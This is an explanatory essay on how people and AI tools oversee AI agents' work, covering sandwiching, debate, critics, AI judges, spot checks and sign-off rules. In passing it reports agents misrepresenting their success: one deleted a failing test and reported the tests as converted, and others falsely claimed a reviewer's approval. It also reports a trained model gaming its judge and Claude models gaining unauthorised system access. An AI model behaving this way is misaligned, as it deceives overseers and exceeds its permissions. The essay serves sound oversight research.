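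The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later studies found it in experts as well as novices. One reason may be that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A manager who knows that the billing program calculates tax may feel they know how it does so.

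The theory concerns people's opinion of their own understanding, not of the work. To get from there to overrating, a judge has to reason that they understand the work and would have seen any serious problems. Suppose the distant judge notices 25% of defects but believes they notice 75%. They divide the number they find by 0.75 instead of 0.25, and on average rate the AI report

8 − 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 6.7

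and the human report

6 − 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 5.7

Overseers overrate the AI report by about 2.7 points and the human report by about 0.7. If this is what happens, asking overseers to explain how a change works before they rate it should lower their ratings.

That prediction is less specific than it looks. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three preregistered studies that explaining one thing made people report knowing less about unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for instance, they thought they knew less about how snow forms. So an overseer who became more cautious after explaining a code change might have become more modest in general, without finding any gap in their understanding of that change.

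AI may make the illusion worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one, so a detailed answer from a language model can raise their opinion of their own understanding. In the closest test, an experiment by Chromik and colleagues described in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who read explanations of how an AI model makes decisions felt they understood it, but then did poorly at predicting what it would decide in new cases. They were overconfident about their understanding of the model, but they weren't rating its work. There seems to be no published experiment in which people rated a piece of AI work before and after trying to explain it.

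### Does distance make people think in the abstract?

Another possible explanation is construal level theory. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman propose that people think about distant events in terms of a few abstract features and about near ones in terms of concrete details. They focus on distance in time but expect the same effect from distance in space, social distance, and whether an event is real or hypothetical. Their claim is about people who have the same information. An executive often has less information about a code change than its reviewer, and the theory isn't needed to explain why a detail missing from the summary doesn't affect the executive's rating.

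According to the theory, distance should make something look better only when its abstract description is more attractive than its concrete one. Trope and Liberman give the example of "helping another person", which sounds better than giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night. But "cheating" sounds worse than looking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers, so distance should make that act seem worse. Similarly, "AI fixed the billing fault" may sound better than a description of the forty changed lines, while "AI decides who gets a loan" may sound worse than a description of a careful lending process.

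A later paper, *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action* (2004), makes a more definite prediction. It proposes that arguments for an action are more abstract than arguments against it, because people consider the drawbacks only if the benefits seem large enough. In its experiments, participants thought of more advantages and fewer disadvantages for new exam procedures and public policies when these were further in the future. An executive planning next year's use of AI agents might do the same. But the experiments were about future actions, so the result may not apply to rating a finished code change.

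The theory's basic claim has also done badly in a large replication. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions described actions more abstractly when the actions were more distant. For distance in time, the effect size was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study. With an effect of 0.92, someone thinking about the distant future would think more abstractly than someone thinking about the near future about 74% of the time. With 0.08, the figure is 52%, and chance alone would give 50%.

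Spatial distance and likelihood had similarly small effects, which could be zero. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for how positive the answer options sounded. Calderon and colleagues did not test whether distance changes people's evaluations, so the finding about advantages and disadvantages might still hold for some other reason.

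Nobody seems to have tested construal level theory on ratings of AI work either. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) considers the theory as an explanation of how language models affect research, but calls it untested. The theory is a weaker candidate than the illusion of explanatory depth because of the failed replication and because overseers usually lack the details in the first place.

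### When distance makes no difference or lowers the rating

Distance from the details can't raise ratings much if the work has few defects to miss. A judge who sees only a quarter of the defects will still be right about work that has none. If AI work has fewer hidden defects than human work, the judge will overrate the human work more, because they miss more defects in it. This may already be true of short answers to law students' questions, where professors flagged fewer of the AI's answers as harmful than of their colleagues'.

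Distrust can also offset missed defects, or even make the rating too low. Suppose the judge who gives the AI report a 7 has read about AI disasters and assumes the report has five defects they didn't find. They lower their rating to 2, although the report is worth 4. People who think highly of their own abilities may be especially likely to overcorrect like this. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which participants who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

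People close to the work can still have such doubts. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people rated creative work they had made with AI as less creative than work they had made without it. They also felt less connected to the work made with AI, which may have lowered their opinion of it. But they were comparing different pieces, and nobody else judged those pieces, so we can't rule out that the work made with AI really was less creative.

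Finally, close reading can reveal strengths as well as defects. If a judge notices the same share q of both, and each strength is worth one point, then

overrating = (1 − q) × (number of defects − number of strengths)

A clumsily written AI proof might have a surface quality of 5, plus one defect and three strengths that only a careful reader would notice, such as a step that covers a case everyone else forgot. If each of these counts for one point, the proof is worth 7. A judge who notices a quarter of them gives it 5.5 on average, and one who notices three-quarters gives it 6.5. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's answers to the physics problems looked wrong until the experts found the errors in their own solutions.

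## Can AI assistance give a distant overseer the missing detail?

Overseers who can't read all of an AI system's work increasingly rely on summaries, critiques or verdicts from other AI models. This help is useful only if it supplies the details that decide whether the work is good. In the billing program, that detail is that the tax calculation now exists in two places. A manager who has never opened the code can ask about the duplicate if a critique mentions it, but a verdict of "looks good" gives them no more detail than the agent's own summary did.

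### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such help. It has the name sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The test has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model, using the kind of help that the researchers want to test and no advice from experts.
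3. The non-experts stop when they are confident in the results.
4. Experts check the results, and the researchers see how often the non-experts were right.

The non-experts are in the position that everyone would be in with a system more capable than any expert, except that here somebody can tell them afterwards where they went wrong. A natural measure of success is the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the help closes:

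share of gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) ÷ (expert − unassisted)

If non-experts get 50% of answers right alone and 65% with help, and experts get 80%, the help has closed half of the gap.

Anthropic ran a simplified version in 2022. People answered difficult exam questions, or had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. They could consult a chat assistant that often made mistakes.

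| Task | Unassisted | Assisted | Experts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90.0% | 0.55 |
| Long stories | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 0.63 |

When asked the questions directly, the assistant scored 57.2% and 59.2%, so people working with it did much better than either did alone. But the expert figures are published estimates, since no experts took part. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would. The results come from only four people per task, because Anthropic left out one person on each who had done very well without help.

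With the assistant, people's confidence on the exam questions rose more than their accuracy did. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underestimating their accuracy to overestimating it by about five points.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that people were less likely to answer an exam question correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They suggest that much of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest.

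A rough calculation supports this. The exam questions had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 57% right. If they copy the assistant instead of guessing, and it is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, they will get

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

The actual figure was 75.4%, so the strategy could explain the whole gain even if nobody examined the assistant's reasoning. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. People working with the stories often asked for quotations and checked them against the text, which may explain the rest. Copying works only while people know things the model doesn't, so the gain from it would shrink as models improved.

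### Counting false acceptances

An overseer can become much more accurate and still overrate AI work. Suppose two people each judge 100 pieces of AI work, half of them right and half wrong.

| | Accepts right work | Accepts wrong work | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90% | 50% | 70% | 25 | 5 |
| Balanced judge | 70% | 30% | 70% | 15 | 15 |

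Both judges are 70% accurate, but the lenient one overrates the work by 20 percentage points and the balanced one doesn't overrate it. Accuracy becomes more misleading as AI improves. If 90% of the work is right, the lenient judge's accuracy rises to 86% and the balanced judge's stays at 70%, while someone who approves everything unread scores 90%. A test of oversight therefore needs to report the share of wrong work that people accept separately from their accuracy.

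*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can leave out. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a statement was true. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification, or worked through a version of the question that Gemini had split into parts. The most common answer among three people counted as the group's answer.

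| Kind of help | Accuracy on all questions | Change where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task splitting | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so for the candidate answers, the gains and losses almost cancel out:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

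With the help, people became much worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is the main reason to have a person check. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the help made little difference. People wrongly accepted 18.8% of detailed unsafe plans as safe with candidate answers and 15.1% with task splitting, up from 10.3%.

Shi and colleagues warn that they can't be sure the help caused these differences, because the comparison was not a randomised experiment. The model answers used for comparison were also not always the ones people saw. Results varied a lot between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, but candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

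### Critiques and evidence

An AI-written critique lists possible faults, so the overseer can go straight to them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' output, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

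Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's answers. The stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In some runs, a critic based on the same stronger model also said whether it agreed and why. The critic lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairs and barely changed false rejections. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

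The critic helped when it gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails. In the two pairs where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and none of the judges were people. Still, a human overseer could also pass on a critic's opinion without running the program on the input in question.

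Jain and colleagues found something similar with human judges. They asked people to decide whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and tried ten kinds of AI help. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. People who see a quotation still have to decide whether it supports the sentence. People who see a verdict can skip that step, and an explanation can make skipping it seem reasonable. Similarly, the programmers who judged AI-written assertions were no more accurate when they had plain-English comments.

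The most accurate arrangement in this experiment had an AI fact-checker judge most sentences and people judge only the 280 where it was least confident. On its own, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unaided people. But on those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

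This success may be hard to repeat. As the people gained practice, the quotations stopped helping and the AI's verdicts began to do harm. Shi and colleagues also tried dividing questions between people and models according to confidence. On 12.7% of all questions, people working alone were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of models, forms of help and ways of measuring confidence, even the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than using whichever source was more accurate overall, because the models' confidence was too poor a guide to when they were wrong.

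Critics can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model soon learned to get wrong answers approved. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. By the same formula as in sandwiching, the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

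(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The critic was in training and earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. This bias made the judge too harsh on solutions rather than too generous. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but it also cut explanations that might have helped the judge.

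### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. Each side is meant to have a reason to point out what the other leaves out. If one model argued that the billing change was ready for use, its opponent would gain by mentioning the copied tax calculation.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and other methods on 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic airliners. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people questioned a single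 AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. Guessing would give 50%, so the debate group started unusually low and ended only moderately above chance. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the final difference of about 9 points between debate and the adviser has a margin of error of about 15 points.

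*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a clearer difference from an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser. The adviser also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. An overseer who reads only an agent's defence of its own work could likewise become more confident without learning anything about the work's faults.

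But these advisers were much less reliable than a good AI model usually is. Researchers assigned them the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always followed the adviser would have scored 50%. A model that chooses its own answer may be right 90% of the time, which makes it hard to do better than following it. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case with 192 people and a model that was right on 75% of the questions. People who talked to the model scored 69%. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly better, and neither group beat the model alone. The second group did better on questions the model got wrong, where an overseer most needs help, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

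Debate may work best when the overseer can't see the material. Carro and colleagues recount that experiments in 2023 and 2024 found debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, the benefit was inconsistent. Debate seems better at making up for an overseer's shallow inspection than for missing expertise. A debater can quote the line that settles a question about a story, but a manager who reads the two tax calculations may still not know why having two is a problem.

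Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced the human judge with a weaker AI model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give.

### Splitting a task into parts

Judging a whole piece of work at once can be too hard for a non-expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who direct AI-built software but can't program. It notes that reviewing a large program takes a lot of expertise. Problems in the code can also distract a reviewer from whether the program does what the user wanted. A natural response is to split the work into questions small enough for a person to answer. Iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, combines answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one.

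Splitting a task into small questions gives an overseer the missing detail only if people answer those questions themselves. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the model was supposed to fill in the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to people. On one set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing open. People mostly read through the AI's answers, which probably explains why they repeated more of its mistakes.

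In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people had to find the answers themselves. Each of 106 freelancers judged a GPT-4 model's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, spending about 20 minutes on online research per question. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions to look up, written by the same model. For a Lojban translation, one of these was what the word "klaku" means. The list did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the lists were likely to be useful.

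The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that each time people confirmed a claim in the answer, they trusted its conclusion more. A wrong answer can contain nine true statements and one false one, so someone who checks three of the true ones will feel reassured. The freelancers had recorded their own opinion before seeing the model's answer, so that precaution isn't enough to prevent misplaced confidence. Ten other people who did the same research without AI help were right 73% of the time, so the model's answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

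Checks are more reliable when researchers know how often each one fails. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the overseer accepts an answer only because it has passed a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim passes. If that limit is 20% and the checks are independent, a false claim passes three of them at most

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the time. The AI's answers can influence which question comes next, however, so the limit has to hold whatever has happened earlier in the conversation. An overseer who lets the agent choose what to show, as the freelancers' lists in effect did, has no such guarantee.

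Researchers can also divide the checking among experts when no single expert understands the whole task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a way to estimate an AI system's accuracy when experts can only say that certain answers are wrong. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will have picked the ruled-out option a third of the time, so

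error rate = 3 × share of answers that experts ruled out

If experts ruled out 10% of the model's answers, about 30% of its answers are wrong. An overseer can use this estimate to judge how far to trust the system in general, but not to find the two-thirds of wrong answers that the experts didn't rule out.

Some faults show up only when the parts are compared, like the copied tax calculation or the two lease clauses that contradict each other. Someone still has to work out whether the parts fit together, and that is often as hard as answering the original question.

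### AI models as judges

The cheapest way to supervise a lot of AI work is to have another model grade it and show people only the scores. The scores are useful only if they reflect what a careful person would notice.

For stories, AI assistance does not seem to supply the missing detail. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and an AI judge rate 100 human and 100 AI stories without knowing who had written them. People rated the two sets about equally good, with the AI stories significantly ahead on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and level of detail. The AI judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11.

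| Average over the 11 qualities (1 to 5) | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 4.89 | 4.49 |
| People | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| Overrating by the AI judge | 1.59 | 1.34 |

Compared with people's ratings, the judge overrated everything, and it overrated AI stories by only about a quarter of a point more than the others. Most of the error was therefore general leniency. The judge's true preference for AI stories may be larger, because it gave every AI story the maximum score on six of the qualities and could not go higher. These scores would give an editor almost no help in choosing between AI stories, since nearly all of them look perfect.

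AI judges have been lenient with code too. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether short functions did what their descriptions required. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong ones. Some of the functions were written by people, so this figure doesn't show that the judge preferred AI code. GPT-4-turbo is also far weaker than current models. Running tests was a more reliable check, but before the experiment the researchers had to discard 26 of the benchmark's 230 Java problems because a function that did nothing useful passed the tests.

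The largest comparison with experts concerns research ideas. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose hypotheses based on recent papers, then collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists who had written those papers. Three AI judges rated hypotheses on the same scale. None of their ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, such as novelty or the chance of being true, so each judge's scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The judges mostly gave scores a little above the middle of the scale, so they rarely singled out very good or very bad ideas.

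Scientists are an imperfect reference because they preferred ideas that resembled their own. They also disagree with each other. When Bao and colleagues looked at conference reviews, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. No judge could match such varied opinions perfectly, but a model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings did better than the untrained judges. It picked the idea that a biologist would consider more novel 69% of the time. The untrained judges had therefore missed something that a model can learn, though a model trained this way will also learn the scientists' biases.

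This study shows that a research director who lets a model rank AI-written ideas will often get a different ranking from a specialist's. It can't show whether AI judges favour AI research over human research, because all the ideas came from AI.

### Proofs that a machine can check

For some work, an overseer doesn't need to trust anyone's judgment of the details. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a program checks that it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the stated claim holds, even if no person has read the proof. This avoids the problem with AI judges, because a confident tone or a neat layout has no effect on the result.

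A person still has to check that the claim is the right one. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort a list and proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that claim too. The overseer has to notice that the claim should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Reading a claim is usually much less work than reading the program or proof, but people also make mistakes with claims, as the programmers did with one-line assertions.

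In the billing program, an agent could correctly prove that every invoice uses the current tax rate, and the copied calculation would still cause wrong invoices a year later. To rule that out, the agent would have to prove that every invoice will use the new rate after someone changes it in one place. The overseer could ask for that proof without reading any code, but would need to know that tax rates change. An accountant might think to ask for it before a programmer does.

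## Who should sign off on the work of AI agents?

Sign-off means that a named person approves work before anyone uses it and takes responsibility for that approval. One signature often covers both whether the work serves its purpose and whether it is correct. A manager may be the best judge of purpose because they know what the organisation needs. Judging correctness takes someone who can find the defects, usually someone closer to the details.

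In the billing program, the manager can confirm that the agent fixed the fault customers complained about, but only someone who reads the code can decide whether the copied tax calculation is acceptable. If the manager signs off on both, the tax calculation may go unreviewed.

The rules for reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, separate two judgments. Someone who adds the tag "Reviewed-by" to a change states that it is worthwhile and that it is "free of known issues" that would count against including it. This works when the reviewer knows both the code and what the project needs. An executive who orders work from an agent often knows only what the organisation needs.

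### What the person checking correctness needs

Whoever signs off on the correctness of an agent's work needs the competence to recognise likely defects, access to the full work, enough time to review it, and the authority to refuse approval. General experience doesn't guarantee that competence. For example, years of programming did not predict who would catch the incorrect AI-written assertions.

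Access to the work itself matters because an agent's account of it can hide faults. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent, assigned to update a project's tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. A deleted test can't fail, so a manager who saw only the summary and the test results would have noticed nothing wrong. The list of changed lines would have shown the deletion.

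In other sessions, agents added changes to a project without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes. A record of approval should therefore come directly from the person who gave it, never from the agent that requested it.

A reviewer's lack of time is easy to miss because a rushed signature looks the same as a careful one. A reviewer who needs 15 minutes to check a change properly and has four hours a day for reviewing can check 16 changes. If agents submit 60 a day, the reviewer can spend four minutes on each or check 16 properly and leave 44 unread. The organisation may get 60 signatures either way.

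### What METR learned from withheld examples

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how access can change an expert's opinion. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read an internal version of the report and assessed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards.

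The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. If they were right, an equally competent expert with only the public version would have overrated the monitoring. Outsiders can't check whether the reviewers were right because they can't see the examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access because they worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. METR had extensive internal data as well as the report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

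The public version of that section also expressed more certainty than the private one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report put AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but described a higher figure as plausible. Readers of the public version would have been too confident in a roughly correct number.

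METR had no power to refuse, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. These are good reasons not to treat METR's reviews as sign-off, but the reviews can still be useful as a second opinion. METR did publish criticism of the company that had given it access.

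### What can spot checks find?

When nobody has time to check everything, a reviewer can check a random sample. Let d be the share of items that are defective, r the share of defects that the reviewer recognises, and n the number of items checked. If the batch is large, then

chance of finding at least one defect = 1 − (1 − d × r)ⁿ

The table shows the result when 5% of items are defective.

| | Sample of 20 | Sample of 59 |
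|---|---|---|
| Reviewer recognises every defect | 64% | 95% |
| Reviewer recognises half of the defects | 40% | 78% |

If 5% of items are defective, a reviewer who recognises half of the defects would have to check 119 items to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Rarer faults also need larger samples. At the 2% rate Zhang found for serious misrepresentation, even a perfect reviewer would need to read 149 sessions for the same chance.

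A clean sample is also weaker evidence when the reviewer misses defects. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in a sample of 59 items, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the work is defective. If the reviewer recognises only half of the defects, the same result gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% is defective.

Few organisations know r, the share of faults their reviewers catch. They could estimate it by planting known faults in some of the work, provided these are about as hard to spot as real ones. A reviewer who finds 10 of 20 planted faults has an r of roughly 50%.

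Spot checks show whether to trust a batch, but they don't make the unchecked items safe. In a batch of 1,000 items with 50 defective ones, a sample of 59 contains about three of them on average. The other 47 or so go out unless finding those three leads someone to check the rest. Sampling also tends to miss faults that appear only when someone compares two items.

Sampling works worst for rare but severe faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents.

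If each of those three incidents appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 59 would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, people would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts. Anthropic instead used an AI agent to search all the transcripts.

That search still missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only after coming across them while preparing material for METR. It then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar severity. When faults are this rare, every item needs at least an automated check, and somebody has to make sure the list of items is complete.

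### Does calling an agent an employee weaken checking?

Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation chart or a workflow chart.

The researchers then ran an experiment and analysed results from 813 of these managers. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, either budgets or job descriptions, with built-in errors. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups.

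Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. It did seem to affect managers whose organisations already had agents on their org charts. Each figure in the right-hand column below is the average in the AI tool group plus the estimated effect of the label.

| Managers in organisations with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
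| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a further review when this could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

These managers caught fewer errors, perhaps because they looked less carefully, and passed more of the job to somebody else. Asking for further review was not in itself a mistake, since the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors. Under the AI employee label, these managers' requests matched their performance more often. But an organisation that relies on further reviews needs a second reviewer who does the work the first one left undone.

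The evidence is only suggestive. If 23% of the managers in the experiment also had agents on their charts, each label was tested on only about 60 of those managers. The effect on further reviews differed clearly between organisations with and without agents on their charts, but the difference in how managers assigned responsibility could more easily be due to chance.

The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, but ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. They may have checked ALEX-3's work less because they imagined six months of good work. However, the human employee had also been there for six months without a similar drop in checking, which counts against this explanation.

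BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarizes the study but leaves out most of these qualifications. It reports that, among more than 1,200 managers, those who thought an AI employee had done the work found 18% fewer errors, but it doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a minority of the managers. An executive who read only this summary would think the label affects managers in general.

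Even so, organisations have good reason to avoid blaming the agent. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, reports that one manager told the researchers that people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when an agent named Kevin goes wrong. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that AI "can't be hired or fired", so a person has to be responsible.

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, partly because this makes people readier to adopt them. Much of this advice is compatible with the experiment, because Fuller also wants humans to stay responsible for oversight, and an organisation can define an agent's job precisely without giving it a name and a manager. Fuller's claim about adoption does conflict with the finding by Kropp, Bedard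 and colleagues that treating AI as an employee did not meaningfully raise people's intention to use it.

### What do existing rules require of a signature?

Lawyers already sign for work that they did not write. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that evidence supports, or is likely to support, its factual claims. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawsuit in which a filing cited invented cases, the lawyer who signed had left the research to a colleague and had not read the cases. The court fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

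The amount of checking the rule requires varies. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read every one if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Like any spot check, this could miss a ruinous clause in one unusual contract.

Engineers' rules are stricter about the signer's connection to the work. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans outside their competence, or plans "not prepared under their direction and control". An engineer who only receives a finished design from an agent and thinks it looks good would have trouble meeting that standard. The code does let one engineer coordinate a whole project while qualified specialists sign their own parts. Sign-off on large pieces of agents'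 work could be divided the same way, as long as the coordinator checks that the parts fit together.

Software projects have begun to write rules specifically for AI. The Linux kernel's guidance forbids AI agents to add the tag "Signed-off-by" to a change. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-written code, add their own tag and take full responsibility. The tag certifies that the person has the legal right to contribute the code, not that the code works. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read AI-written code before asking others to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-written contributions in 2024.

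LLVM's rule protects the maintainers' time as well as the code. If a contributor produces a change in a minute and the maintainer needs an hour to find that it is wrong, the contributor has shifted almost all of the work to the maintainer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

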